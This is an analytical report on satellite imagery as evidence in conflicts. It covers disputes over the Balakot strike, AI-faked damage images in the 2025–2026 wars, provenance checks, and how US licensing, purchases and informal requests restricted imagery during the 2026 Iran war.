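An Indian analyst thought that bombs had probably hit the site and that Pakistan had repaired it before 4 March, according to Military Periscope's *Imagery Shows Site Of Indian Strike Largely Intact* (2019). An earlier picture from European Space Imaging could test this. FORCE's *Only time will tell whether the Balakot air strikes were a gamechanger* quotes an account that dates the picture to the day after the strike. If that date is right, Pakistan would have had about a day to repair several roofs so that they looked undamaged.

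India's air force said it had better evidence. According to Newslaundry's *Balakot and the problem of Battle Damage Assessment* (2019), it gave the government twelve radar images that it said showed entry holes in the roofs. Outsiders could not examine them. That June, the team marketing the Rafale fighter at the Paris Air Show showed a magazine photocopies of a satellite picture with three holes in a roof. When asked whether someone might have doctored the picture, one team member replied, "I don't think so, but who knows", according to an account quoted by FORCE.

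India's bombs most likely missed their target. DFRLab's *Surgical Strike in Pakistan a Botched Operation* found impacts only in woodland, about 100 metres from the nearest building. India could still change that judgement by releasing its radar images with enough data for others to check them.

When India next struck Pakistan, in May 2025, officials showed video and satellite images of the targets at a press conference. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) saw this as a lesson from Balakot. The Centre for Air Power Studies (2025), an Indian think tank, published Maxar pictures of damaged Pakistani air bases and wrote that the attacks had brought Pakistan "to its knees". The pictures could support claims of damage to buildings, but hardly that broader conclusion.

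### When analysts disagree with each other

The Balakot pictures also divided analysts who accepted that the buildings were standing. ASPI's researchers tried to explain how such an accurate bomb could have missed, and one explanation involved an error in the target's recorded height. A rebuttal in ThePrint said that over thick forest the air force would have brought the bombs down at 80 degrees or steeper. The angle matters a great deal:

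horizontal miss = height error ÷ tangent of the impact angle

At 45 degrees, a height error of 100 metres produces a miss of 100 metres, but at 80 degrees the same miss requires an implausible error of more than 550 metres. ThePrint also complained that ASPI had moved the supposed target between reports without saying why, and noted that the bomb steers partly by comparing the ground with stored pictures. Better satellite images would not have resolved the dispute, because it was about how the pilots had set up the weapon.

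In November 2018, five months after Kim Jong Un met Donald Trump in Singapore, CSIS researchers published pictures of Sakkanmol, a North Korean missile base. They said they had located 13 of the country's roughly 20 undeclared bases. The New York Times wrote that the bases suggested "a great deception".

Critics, including South Korea's presidential office, accepted that the base existed but objected that intelligence agencies had long known about it and that Kim had never promised to close it. The main picture also dated from March, before the Singapore meeting. The researchers' finding was about buildings, and the news report added the claim of "deception". The critics were right to object to that word, since leaving the base open broke no promise. But the researchers rightly pointed out that North Korea was keeping its missile force ready while it won publicity for dismantling a test site.

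### AI-generated satellite images

Anyone can now take a real satellite picture from Google Earth and have an AI tool add craters and smoke. Fakes circulated during the fighting between India and Pakistan in 2025 and became far more common during the 2026 war with Iran, according to DW's *Fact check* (2026). Symeon Papadopoulos, a media verification researcher, told DW that most people know so little about satellite images that they would probably not notice a small change.

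The Tehran Times, a newspaper aligned with the Iranian state, posted "before" and "after" images that supposedly showed an American radar in Qatar destroyed by Iran. The post had more than 950,000 views. The location was actually an American naval base in Bahrain. The "before" image matched a Google Earth image from 10 February 2025, down to the positions of the vehicles. The "after" image had extra buildings, and Google's SynthID tool found a hidden watermark that Google's AI puts in images it generates, according to AAP's *Fake footage of US-Iran war floods social media*.

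Yet Iran had attacked the base in Bahrain, and genuine pictures from Planet and Airbus showed damage there. An attack may therefore have happened even if a picture of it is fake. A clumsy fake could even help a government hide real damage, because readers who had seen it exposed might doubt the genuine pictures too.

Fact-checkers exposed other fakes by comparing them with the real place. Thompson (2026), in *Fact Check*, showed that a supposed picture of a wrecked radar in Qatar looked nothing like the actual radar. Full Fact could not match the buildings in another picture to any American base it checked in Kuwait (*Fake photo of damaged US base in Kuwait shared online*). Someone impersonated the Chinese analysis firm MizarVision on X and posted a picture of a burning refinery in Qatar. The oil tanks were real, but the smoke plumes were nearly identical, as if one had been copied. MizarVision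 had already warned that it had no account on X.

These forgers made elementary mistakes, and a careful one would be harder to catch. Fact-checkers can list only the fakes they detect, so the known fakes are a biased sample. If a forger took a recent picture that nobody else had seen and added a plausible hole to one roof, fact-checkers would have no old Google Earth image to compare it with and no repeated smoke to spot. Detection software helps only modestly. One tool rated a fake of burning oil fields as 73% likely to be AI-generated, and DW warned that such tools also flag genuine pictures.

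### What records and files can prove

The safer approach is to trace a picture back to the company that took it. A buyer can then compare the original file, which carries a catalogue number, with the version in circulation.

A company can also sign its files digitally. Its software calculates a short code from the file's contents and signs the code with a secret key. Altering even one pixel will almost certainly change the code, so anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the file is the one the company signed. C2PA, an industry standard for recording where photographs and videos come from, works this way. Social media sites often strip these records when users upload a picture, so a missing signature is weak evidence of forgery.

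| Evidence | What it can establish | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue entry | The company lists a picture of that place at that time | Whether the picture in circulation is the same one |
| Original file | Whether someone altered the published copy | Whether the company altered the file or its date |
| Digital signature | Nobody has changed the file since the company signed it | Whether the file was accurate when the company signed it |
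| AI watermark | Someone made or edited the picture with a particular AI tool | Whether an unmarked picture is genuine |
| Another company's picture | One company's mistake or forgery is an unlikely explanation | Whether the same government influences both companies |

None of this helps with an honest picture under a misleading caption. The Sakkanmol images would have passed every test in the table.

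### When does the company's nationality matter?

Governments and their supporters are selective about when they distrust American imagery. Peskov dismissed Maxar for its ties to the Pentagon, but after the MH17 verdict Moscow complained that it could not see the American government's own pictures. *Indian claims of Balakot airstrike debunked by international media* (2019), in Pakistan's Express Tribune, relied on Planet's images without apparent concern about where the company was based. India's defenders mostly argued about the bombs in 2019, and six years later an Indian think tank presented Maxar's pictures as proof.

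Müller gives two reasons why exposure can fail even when the evidence is good. In a polarised debate, each camp recognises only its own experts. The accused state may also be able to cut off its national debate from the international one, as he argues Russia and China have done. On that account, Peskov only had to give Russians a reason not to care what was in Maxar's catalogue, even if he convinced no one who could search it.

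A public denial is also poor evidence of what officials believe, because an accused government usually knows the truth already and can use the company's nationality as a reason to dispute the images. Moscow could ask its own soldiers what was on Yablunska Street. At least one Soviet official had conceded in private that the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the ABM Treaty.

A supplier's nationality is a much better reason for doubt when a government is trying to learn about another country. Suppose Iran buys pictures of an American air base from an American company, and the pictures show empty runways. The company would be foolish to erase aircraft from them, because a Chinese or European satellite might have photographed the base the same morning. It would be safer to sell the pictures from Monday and Wednesday, when the runways were empty, and hold back Tuesday's, which shows aircraft. Every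 file Iran received would be genuine, and Iran would probably need a supplier in another country to find out what it had missed.

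## The legal and commercial means of restricting imagery

A government can order a satellite imagery company to withhold pictures if the company needs a licence from it. It can also buy exclusive rights to the pictures or ask the company to withhold them. American officials have so far avoided formal orders, partly because they feared losing in court.

### Licences and shutter control

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 requires states to authorise and supervise what their companies do in space. The United States does this for imaging satellites through the licensing system of the 1992 act, which the Commerce Department runs through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

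In March 1994 President Clinton signed a directive that opened the way for companies to sell much sharper satellite images. In return the government kept shutter control, the power to order a licensed firm to stop collecting or releasing imagery of an area. The directive also provided for blackout zones and control over distribution (Kruczek, *When Washington Closes the Shutter*, 2026). Under the rules that applied until 2020, the government could restrict certain data to itself and to recipients it approved (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017).

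A 2017 memorandum between government departments, reprinted in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), sets the procedure for ordering companies to restrict imagery. Either the defense secretary must decide that national security requires the order, or the secretary of state must decide that foreign policy or an international obligation requires it. Neither can delegate the decision. The Commerce Department then notifies the companies immediately. If the commerce secretary thinks the order is a mistake, it still takes effect while the White House resolves the disagreement.

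According to the memorandum, limits should cover the smallest area and last for the shortest period necessary. Officials also have to consider milder measures, such as delaying pictures or lowering their quality.

A company would find these limits hard to enforce. The memorandum creates no legal rights, and shutter-control orders are not on the list of decisions that companies can appeal to the Commerce Department. Even for decisions on the list, nobody can appeal the military reasoning behind them. A company that thought an order covered too large an area would probably have to sue in federal court, and it could not rely on the memorandum alone.

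### What the 2020 rule changed

In 2019 the Commerce Department proposed to regulate satellites according to how much risk they posed to national security. Companies objected that almost all satellites would count as high-risk. NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) explains that the department dropped the idea and instead based the final rule's three tiers on whether anyone else already sold the same data.

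| Tier | Who else offers substantially the same data | Shutter control | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside the American licensing system, usually a foreign company | No | None |
| 2 | Only other American licensees | Yes | Consent needed for detailed pictures of other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | Yes | As for Tier 2, plus temporary limits, normally for three years at most |

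The reasoning was that an order to American companies achieves little if a customer can get the same picture abroad. There were roughly 29 foreign imaging systems in 2006, and by 2020 NOAA estimated that more than 250 others had started operating or were planned. American licences had become a handicap in some markets. They prevented radar companies from selling images with detail finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors sold images with detail as fine as 0.24 metres. NOAA concluded that the American government would have to get better at hiding its own activities, since it could not stop foreign satellites from photographing them.

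When NOAA assigns a tier, it compares how sharp a system's images are, how often it returns to a place, what colours it records and how much ground it covers. Airbus matches Vantor for sharpness but has a smaller fleet, so Vantor's satellites might still belong in Tier 2. Since 2020, not every American licence has included shutter control, although articles about it often assume that every licence does.

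A system can move to a lower tier when foreign competitors catch up, but it does not move back if they go out of business. The rule also has a gap in wartime. An American company may be in Tier 1 because one European company sells equivalent pictures. If the European company stops selling them when a war starts, an order restricting the American company's imagery would be effective, but the government has given up the power to issue one.

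On 19 July 2023 NOAA removed 39 of the temporary limits on the most advanced systems after the Pentagon failed to make a compelling case for keeping them, according to Breaking Defense (2023).

Looser rules can also preserve some government control, because Washington cannot give orders to a company that has moved abroad. Slides from the Office of Space Commerce say that one aim of the 2020 rule was for companies with the best satellites to choose to operate under American jurisdiction. One informal measure of success was the number of Tier 2 licences. A large number would mean that American companies were ahead of their foreign competitors and that the government could still use shutter control on them in an emergency.

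### The free-speech problem

The government had never formally used shutter control as of May 2026, according to *Blind Spots* (2026), an article in the Columbia Journalism Review. Doug Loverro, a former head of space policy at the Pentagon, gave Breaking Defense two reasons for this. It was unclear how much compensation the government might have to pay, and a broad ban would probably have led news organisations to sue under the First Amendment. He thought they might well have won.

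American courts are especially hostile to "prior restraint", stopping a publication before it appears. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, despite the government's claim that publication would damage national security. News organisations could argue that shutter control does much the same thing as prior restraint. It prevents the public from seeing accurate pictures of important events, and officials might use it to avoid embarrassment as well as to protect troops.

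The government could reply to a First Amendment challenge that its order applies only to the satellite operator, which accepted the condition when it took the licence, and that newspapers remain free to print whatever they have. According to CJR, this largely protects shutter control from such a challenge. The reply is fairly strong if the order limits where the operator can point the camera, since the government can also stop a photographer from flying over a military base. It is weaker if the company already has the picture and wants to publish it, because the order then blocks publication directly. The government also can't always make people give up a constitutional right in exchange for a licence.

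Judges may also ask whether a restraint would work. An order to withhold images of an airfield would be hard to defend if Airbus were selling images of the same airfield. The 2020 rule exempted Tier 1 systems, which removed many of the cases the government was most likely to lose. Loverro's caution still seems sensible for the remaining cases, since no court has ruled on a shutter-control order.

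### The limit on pictures of Israel

The Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, lets American agencies license the collection or sale of satellite imagery of Israel only if the imagery is no more detailed than what is already available commercially. Kruczek describes the amendment as the only American imagery restriction that applies to a particular country.

The limit was 2 metres from 1998, according to a NOAA briefing by Brothers (2020). The Commerce Department changed it to 0.4 metres in July 2020, after finding that several foreign sources readily and consistently sold pictures that sharp (*Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery*, 2020). A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide covers about two pixels at the old limit and about 50 at the new one.

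The change came late. According to Kruczek, Airbus and a South Korean supplier were selling pictures of Israel sharper than 2 metres by 2012, yet the Commerce Department reaffirmed the old limit in October 2018. For about eight years, a hostile army could buy a better picture of an Israeli base from Europe than an American company could legally sell. The limit mainly affected American sellers and the researchers who relied on them. *The US Law Restricting Satellite Imagery of Palestine-Israel*, published by the Palestinian think tank Al-Shabaka, made a similar complaint about lost business, noting that foreign companies were offering detail of 0.4 to 0.7 metres.

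The resolution limit on imagery of Israel applies to every tier and to both new and archived pictures. According to Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*, it was still in force when Hamas attacked Israel in October 2023, although NOAA had recently lifted its other resolution limits. That autumn Maxar was releasing pictures of Ukraine at 30-centimetre resolution but could not release pictures of Israel in the same detail.

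This restriction is at least public, so a company knows exactly what it can sell, and anyone can send the Commerce Department evidence that sharper foreign images are available.

### Germany and Canada

Germany's Satellite Data Security Act of 2007 was more selective. It required companies that sold high-grade imagery to check each order for how detailed the image was, what place it showed, how soon the customer would get it and who the customer was. A sale needed a government permit only if the combination looked sensitive.

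Germany's system of checks and permits can treat a newspaper that wants a week-old picture of an air base differently from an unknown buyer who wants one within the hour. Shutter control is much cruder, since an order can cut off both. A German company can also normally challenge the refusal of a permit in an administrative court. The system's weakness is that a buyer who passes the check may give the picture to someone who would have failed it.

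Canada's Remote Sensing Space Systems Act of 2005 is closer to the American system. It allows the foreign minister to interrupt a satellite's service to protect Canada's international relations, and the defence minister to do so to protect the country or its forces. Ministers can also make a company serve the government before its other customers. Canada's control over licences also mattered when it wanted to share images. In March 2022 the Canadian company MDA announced that Ottawa had authorised it to collect radar images over parts of Ukraine to help the Ukrainian government.

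### Buying every picture

On 7 October 2001, the day American air strikes began in Afghanistan, the National Imagery and Mapping Agency, now the NGA, bought exclusive rights to IKONOS pictures of the country. The initial coverage cost more than $1.9 million, according to Kruczek. IKONOS was the only commercial satellite that could take pictures at one-metre resolution, so a single contract was enough to keep such pictures from everyone else. An executive at Space Imaging, which owned the satellite, called the deal "a wonderful business transaction", while Reporters Without Borders called it "disguised censorship".

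Kruczek says the arrangement lasted about five months. Space Imaging's spokesman, Brender, told RCFP, an American press-freedom group, that it lasted three months and also covered Pakistan. Brender's figure is probably more reliable, since his company signed the contract. He also said all the pictures later became available. By then, journalists had missed the chance to use them to check official accounts of the early bombing.

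An exclusive purchase is harder to challenge in court than an order because the company agreed to the sale and got paid. A newspaper could still argue that the government had bought the pictures to suppress them, but newspapers have no general right to make a company sell to them. According to Loverro, officials thought contract restrictions would be easier to defend for this reason.

American officials did not repeat the purchase when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003, because foreign companies were also selling pictures by then. A similar purchase would be even harder today, because the government would have to make deals with several American companies, some of whose customers already subscribe to pictures of the area, and foreign companies could refuse to take part.

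The NRO nevertheless tried to arrange something similar in advance. Its draft terms for the programme under which it later hired Maxar, Planet and BlackSky included a clause for national crises. If the defense secretary and the director of national intelligence agreed, the NRO could claim all of a company's images of a chosen area, and the company would have to withhold them permanently from anyone the government had not approved.

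The clause was in some ways stricter than shutter control. It would apply to a "significant" area rather than the smallest necessary. The period of collection would be finite, but the pictures from it would stay secret permanently, unlike the IKONOS pictures. The clause also covered every satellite the company operated under an American licence, including any in Tier 1. One industry representative complained to Breaking Defense that the military and intelligence agencies had lost the argument over the 2020 rule and were trying to bring shutter control back. Another was less troubled, saying that companies that take the government's money have to play by its rules.

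An NRO spokesperson said the agency would use the clause only when absolutely necessary. The draft does not show what the companies signed in 2022. If the clause stayed in the final contracts, the companies that signed them would have little basis for a free-speech complaint.

### Closing a customer's account

In early March 2025, days after Trump and Zelensky argued publicly at the White House, the American government suspended Ukraine's accounts on a National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) website for commercial imagery. The site gives approved users access to images that the United States has bought, many of them from Maxar. The suspension was part of a wider pause in American aid and intelligence. On 11 March, Washington agreed to end the intelligence pause after Ukraine said it would accept a 30-day ceasefire if Russia did too.

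The American government was Maxar's customer and could decide who used its subscription, so it could cut off Ukraine's access without Maxar having to stop photographing the country or break a contract with Kyiv. The pictures stayed on the site, and other approved users could still download them. The government did not need a shutter-control order, so the procedure for issuing one did not apply.

This method works only on users who depend on someone else's account. Ukraine could still use its own contracts and other allies' satellites, though it could hardly replace years of arrangements with the United States in a few days. The suspension also made other governments think about their own dependence. According to CJR, companies such as Vantor later saw more interest from governments that wanted their own imaging systems.

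### Threatening the satellites

Russia could threaten American companies' satellites, though it could not license the companies, buy up their pictures of Ukraine or close Ukraine's accounts. On 26 October 2022 Konstantin Vorontsov, a Russian foreign ministry official, told a United Nations committee that "quasi-civilian infrastructure may become a legitimate target for retaliation". He was referring to the commercial satellites that the United States and its allies were using to help Ukraine. The White House replied that it would respond to any attack on American infrastructure.

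Vorontsov's claim had some legal basis. Under the laws of war, a civilian object can become a lawful target if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. A satellite that helps Ukraine choose targets might qualify, while one that photographs flood damage for an insurer would not, but the same satellite can do both on the same day.

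A missile would be an unattractive way for Russia to carry out the threat. When Russia destroyed one of its own old satellites in a test in November 2021, it created more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. Debris from a commercial satellite could endanger Russia's satellites too, and losing one satellite would hardly affect a fleet as large as Planet's. A cyberattack is more practical. About an hour before Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, hackers disabled thousands of modems that connected customers to a satellite owned by Viasat, an American communications company. The United States and the European Union blamed Russia.

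A threat to attack satellites can restrict imagery even if no attack follows, if it frightens investors or insurers. Russia's threat did not stop Maxar from publishing pictures of Russian forces, but it may have brought the imagery companies closer to the American military, since they could not deter Russia themselves.

### Asking companies to hold pictures back

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, pictures from Planet and Maxar showed Israeli troops moving into Gaza. Reports then appeared that Planet was delaying some pictures and obscuring parts of others. CJR reported that Maxar also limited or delayed its imagery. NOAA said it was not considering any additional restrictions, according to Defense One's *US says it won’t tell space-imagery companies to stop showing Gaza photos* (2023).

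Todd Harrison, a defence analyst, told Defense One that Gaza differed from Ukraine because satellite images might show things an American ally wanted to hide, including troop movements and the exact locations of strikes. He described a "soft touch" method in which officials use their leverage as customers to ask companies to be discreet.

Neither Planet nor Maxar said that officials had asked it to hold back pictures of Gaza. Planet said it was still supplying customers, and that its leadership and an ethics committee reviewed how people might misuse its data. Maxar said it was the "primary decision maker" about what it released to the public. Both statements could be true whether or not officials had made a request. A company might also hold back images without being asked, because it can often guess what a customer it wants to keep would prefer.

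There are good reasons to delay releasing an image. A picture of tanks in a field could help someone attack them that evening. A week later it would be much less useful to an attacker, but a journalist could still use it to show which road the tanks had taken. Obscuring part of a picture can be worse for a researcher than delaying it, because the missing part may never be released.

In May 2024 Ukraine announced a memorandum with several satellite companies, which it did not name, to limit the distribution of images of its territory. Ukraine had benefited greatly from commercial imagery in 2022, but it feared that Russia could use such images to find its air defences and repair works.

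The memorandum reversed the Cold War arrangement, in which each superpower promised not to interfere with the other's surveillance satellites. Under the memorandum, Ukraine helped decide who could see pictures of its territory. Its reasons were easy to understand, since it was defending itself against an invasion. But an outsider who found no recent picture of a Ukrainian site would have trouble telling whether the cause was cloud cover, a lack of customers or the memorandum.

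### Why requests are harder to challenge

An American official who makes a request can avoid most of the rules that apply to an order.

| | Shutter-control order | Informal request |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The defense secretary or secretary of state | Potentially any official |
| Area and duration | Should be the smallest and shortest necessary | Whatever the company accepts |
| Companies | American licensees in Tiers 2 and 3 | Any company, including foreign ones |
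| Explanation | The secretary must describe the interest at risk | None required |
| Main obstacle to a lawsuit | Courts' deference on national security | Proving that officials used coercion |

Courts can still review informal pressure. In 1963 the Supreme Court ruled against a Rhode Island commission that had sent distributors lists of books it considered objectionable and reminded them that it could recommend prosecution. In May 2024, in *NRA v. Vullo*, the Court unanimously confirmed that officials may try to persuade a company but may not coerce it in order to suppress views they dislike.

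Coercion is hard to prove. A month after *Vullo*, the Supreme Court rejected a case in which two states and several social media users said that federal officials had pressured platforms to remove posts. The majority held that the plaintiffs had not shown a sufficient link between the officials' actions and the harm they complained of, since the platforms had their own reasons to moderate posts.

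A newspaper that sued because it could not get pictures of Gaza might have to show that an official had threatened Planet, and Planet could answer that it had made its own decision to protect people on the ground. Usually only the official and the company know what the official said. The company is in the best position to sue, but it would be suing a major customer over a request it could have refused. An executive may also sincerely agree with the request, in which case there is nothing to sue about.

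Some requests to withhold imagery are easier to defend than an order would be. If an official tells a company that its next picture will show where a rescue team is hiding, and the company waits a day to release it, no court needs to be involved. The risk is greater when a delay has no end date or covers a large region, because no rule then requires officials to explain why it is still necessary. Nathaniel Raymond, who runs Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, told CJR that the American restrictions of 2026 were "business as usual", except that this time the public knew about them.

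The main weakness of a request to withhold imagery is that a company can refuse. A company that refuses can sell the pictures its competitors are withholding, so those competitors lose business without keeping anything hidden. Officials therefore have a reason to ask every company at once, as Planet said the American government did during the war with Iran.

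## How American firms withheld imagery during the 2026 war with Iran

Planet told its customers about that request on 4 April 2026, five weeks after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran. By then it had been delaying pictures of the region for about a month. In the first week of the war, though, it had sold them freely, and some were awkward for the American government.

### What the first week's pictures showed

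On 2 March CNN published pictures of a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba, in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had just killed six American service members. The Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack or the full death toll, according to CJR. The next day the New York Times published a first survey of the damage to American military sites around the Gulf.

One of the damaged sites was the headquarters of the US Navy's Fifth Fleet in Bahrain. The Space Review reproduces a Planet picture of it that shows the remains of satellite terminals, which had carried much of the American military's fast communications. American readers could learn from the picture that the attack had done serious harm, and Iranian officers could learn that it had hit a valuable target. Much of the later argument about withholding is about this problem, because publishing such a picture makes it available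 to both.

The most damaging pictures for Washington came from Minab, in southern Iran, where a missile hit a girls' primary school on 28 February, in the first hours of the war. Iran says the attack killed about 175 people. CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery* (2026) compares Planet pictures from before and after the strike. They show destroyed buildings inside what appears to be a neighbouring Iranian military base, and another building with a hole in its roof.

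GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) explains that journalists used satellite pictures to establish that a precision weapon had hit the school, and videos to identify the weapon as a Tomahawk, an American cruise missile. The satellite pictures could not show whose missile it was. Donald Trump denied American involvement. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon, said the matter was under investigation and that "open source is not the place" to settle it. By 6 April many news organisations had reported that the military's investigation had found the United States responsible, although Hegseth later told Congress that the investigation was still going on.

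The journalists were probably right, and they could reach their conclusion within days because the pictures came quickly. If Planet had imposed its later 14-day delay from the start of the war, a picture taken on 1 March would have reached most customers on 15 March, and Trump's denial would have been much harder to test in the meantime.

### Planet's three notices

Planet restricted its imagery in three steps, each of which it announced to customers in writing.

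| Notice sent | Area | Hold on new pictures | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | Gulf states, Iraq, Kuwait and "adjacent conflict zones" | 4 days | To protect allied personnel and civilians |
| 9 March | The same, plus all of Iran and nearby allied bases | 14 days | To stop adversaries using pictures to target them |
| 4 April | A designated "Area of Interest" covering Iran and the conflict region | Indefinite, backdated to about 9 March | A request from the US government |

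News reports disagree slightly about the date of Planet's second notice. CJR gives 11 March, but CBS News and Breaking Defense, which both obtained the text, give 9 March. Aaj News' *Planet Labs restricts Middle East satellite imagery* (2026) also says that customers heard on Monday, 9 March. Arana's *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay* (2026) says that Planet announced the change on Tuesday, 10 March. Planet therefore seems to have told its customers first and the press over the following two days.

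The third notice took effect "retroactively from March 9", according to the text quoted in The Wire's *Trump asks satellite imaging firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold visuals* (2026), but CJR gives 8 March, local time. Time zones probably explain the difference, since midnight UTC on 9 March was still the afternoon of 8 March at Planet's headquarters in San Francisco.

Under the 14-day delay, customers should have been able to get pictures taken up to about 21 March by the time the third notice arrived. Backdating the cut-off to 9 March made pictures of nearly two more weeks of the war unavailable, including pictures that had already been held for the required 14 days.

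Planet also changed its account of the government's role. In March it said that it had consulted experts "inside and outside of government", but a spokesperson said that no government had directed or required the change, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. Payload's *Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access* reports a stronger denial, that the March decision did not result from a request or pressure either. Yet three industry sources told Breaking Defense that officials had quietly urged firms to limit what the public could see. Their account is compatible with the first denial, since officials can urge a firm to act without requiring it to, but it is hard to reconcile with the second unless officials approached other firms and not Planet.

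In April the company was much more open. According to Michigan Public (2026), it wrote that the government had asked all imagery providers to "voluntarily implement an indefinite withhold of imagery", and that it expected the policy to last until the conflict ended. Sam Lair, who studies nuclear proliferation at the James Martin Center, told CJR that he welcomed this frankness. It also helped analysts, because a researcher who knows about the hold and finds no recent picture of a base can at least rule out that nobody photographed it.

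### Who could still get the pictures

The April hold was "indefinite", and for many researchers it was nearly a complete blackout. Planet called it "managed access". The company would release pictures of the designated area case by case, for urgent needs or "in the public interest", and pictures from outside that area were unaffected.

Two months later Planet's chief executive, Will Marshall, said people had mischaracterised the policy. "All our core customers continue to have access in that area, straight away," he told investors on 4 June, according to Altagrove's *Planet reports 42% increase in Q1 revenue* (2026). He said the concern was publication, and that media clients got pictures as needed where this would not cause security problems. He didn't name the core customers, but the main ones were presumably defence and intelligence agencies, which supplied most of Planet's revenue.

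According to Marshall, the satellites kept working and Planet's best customers still had access to the imagery. A government with the right contract could check what was happening at an Iranian missile base, while a newspaper had to explain to Planet why it should be given a picture. This served states better than a real blackout would have, but it made it harder for others to check what those states said in public. Planet also got to decide which journalism was in the public interest, even when the story concerned its largest customers.

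The policy did Planet some commercial harm. Several companies, including competitors and at least one prospective customer, said the hold gave Planet's rivals an advantage or raised questions about buying from Planet.

### Vantor and the firms that said nothing

Vantor also restricted its imagery, but said this was its normal practice in wartime. Its controls can limit who may order new images, or buy existing ones, of areas where American and allied forces are operating or that their adversaries are attacking. Tomi Maxted, a spokesperson, said the company decided when to apply these controls and that no government had mandated them.

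After Planet's April email, Vantor told Reuters that the American government had not contacted it, according to The American Bazaar's *Key Iran war photos withheld by satellite company Planet Labs* (2026). This is odd, because Planet had said that the request went to every provider. Officials may have seen no need to ask Vantor, which had restricted pictures of American bases for years and was already doing roughly what they wanted. CJR reports a narrower denial, in which Maxted says that Vantor received no *explicit* requests, and this does not rule out a hint. Planet may also have been repeating an official's exaggerated claim.

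During the war, Vantor changed how it supplied pictures to journalists, or at least how it described doing so. In mid-March it said it would not delay the pictures of Iran and the Middle East that it gives news organisations for free. By early April it had told Breaking Defense that it had slowed the distribution of such pictures in the Persian Gulf. In a blog post in early March, Susanne Hake, a Vantor executive, had written that widely available imagery makes it "much harder to obscure what is actually happening". CJR found that Vantor's one-off releases from the Gulf had stopped within days of that post.

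The pictures that Vantor released to the media at large mostly showed damage to Iranian sites. The company has never given news outlets pictures of American or allied forces. This consistent rule is defensible for a company that supplies the American military, but someone who relied on those releases would have seen only Iran being hit.

The smaller firms mostly kept quiet. Capella and ICEYE did not reply when Breaking Defense and CJR asked about their policies. Umbra did not reply to Breaking Defense, and Satellogic did not reply to CJR. BlackSky declined to comment. The National Reconnaissance Office, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, the Commerce Department and several other parts of the government would not discuss the request with CJR. Planet's email is therefore the main public evidence that the request was made, and it did not name the official or agency responsible.

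### From July to December

Planet began to restore access in early summer. SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026) reported the change on 5 July. Fighting resumed on 7 July, which may have cut the restoration short.

Two days later, *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a Russian-language report from Israel, summarised a New York Times investigation that had found high-resolution images missing far beyond the Gulf, for Djibouti, Cyprus, Crete, South Sudan and Edwards Air Force Base in California. American intelligence officials had earlier confirmed giving companies "guidance" about sensitive areas. According to the report, some operators earned up to 59% of their revenue from American defence and intelligence agencies, which would make such guidance hard to ignore.

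The imagery reseller Apollo Mapping told clients on 6 October, in its *Update On Global Security Zones & Data Delivery Options*, that over the previous six months they might have had trouble ordering sharp pictures of the Middle East and some places in Europe and North America. Planet issued its third notice in the week that period began. Apollo Mapping added that tensions had eased and that the "no-go" zones had shrunk significantly in recent weeks.

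The restrictions were still in place on 11 November, when the New York Times published *The View From Space the U.S. Government Doesn’t Want You to See* (Ballinger and Toombs, 2026), an opinion video by Ollie Ballinger, an open-source researcher and lecturer, and Zach Toombs. In the opening, which survives in a forum copy, Ballinger says that he used to be able to buy good pictures of the Middle East from several American companies, but had faced a blackout for much of the year. *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026), which summarises the rest of the video, reports that the restrictions by then covered wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where American forces were not officially stationed.

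A second round of coverage began on 30 November, when Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported that Planet's limits, imposed at Washington's request, also affected Gaza and southern Lebanon. On 2 December, NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) reported much the same facts, citing the New York Times. Both reports probably draw on the November video, perhaps with some later reporting added. The video is an argument by somebody who had lost access to pictures he needed. His facts may still be right, but the video is a different kind of source from the newspaper's July investigation.

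The restrictions were not total by the autumn. Abdel-Ghani's article includes a Planet image, distributed by Reuters, of a Saudi airport on 18 September. Most likely, Planet and the other firms had eased their limits since the spring without lifting them, and buyers had to ask whether images of each place were available.

### Did Iran use American pictures?

According to CJR, there was no evidence as of May that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company. Several news outlets had reported that Iran got targeting data from Russia and pictures from China, and on 8 May the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying Iran. In September, SatNews' *Russian Satellite Imagery Assists Iranian Targeting of U.S. Military Facilities* (2026) also identified Russia as a source. The summaries of the New York Times' coverage in November and December describe officials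 and members of Congress who feared that Iran could use American pictures.

The absence of public evidence that Iran used American firms' imagery counts for less because such use could have gone unnoticed. Iran could have bought images through an intermediary or found them in newspapers, and American intelligence agencies might have kept any discovery of this secret. Once the firms began withholding imagery, Iran had less of it to use, so the lack of evidence after 9 March may partly show that the policy worked. The first week of the war is the most informative period, because images were freely available while Iran was attacking bases across the Gulf. No public evidence shows Iran using them that week either.

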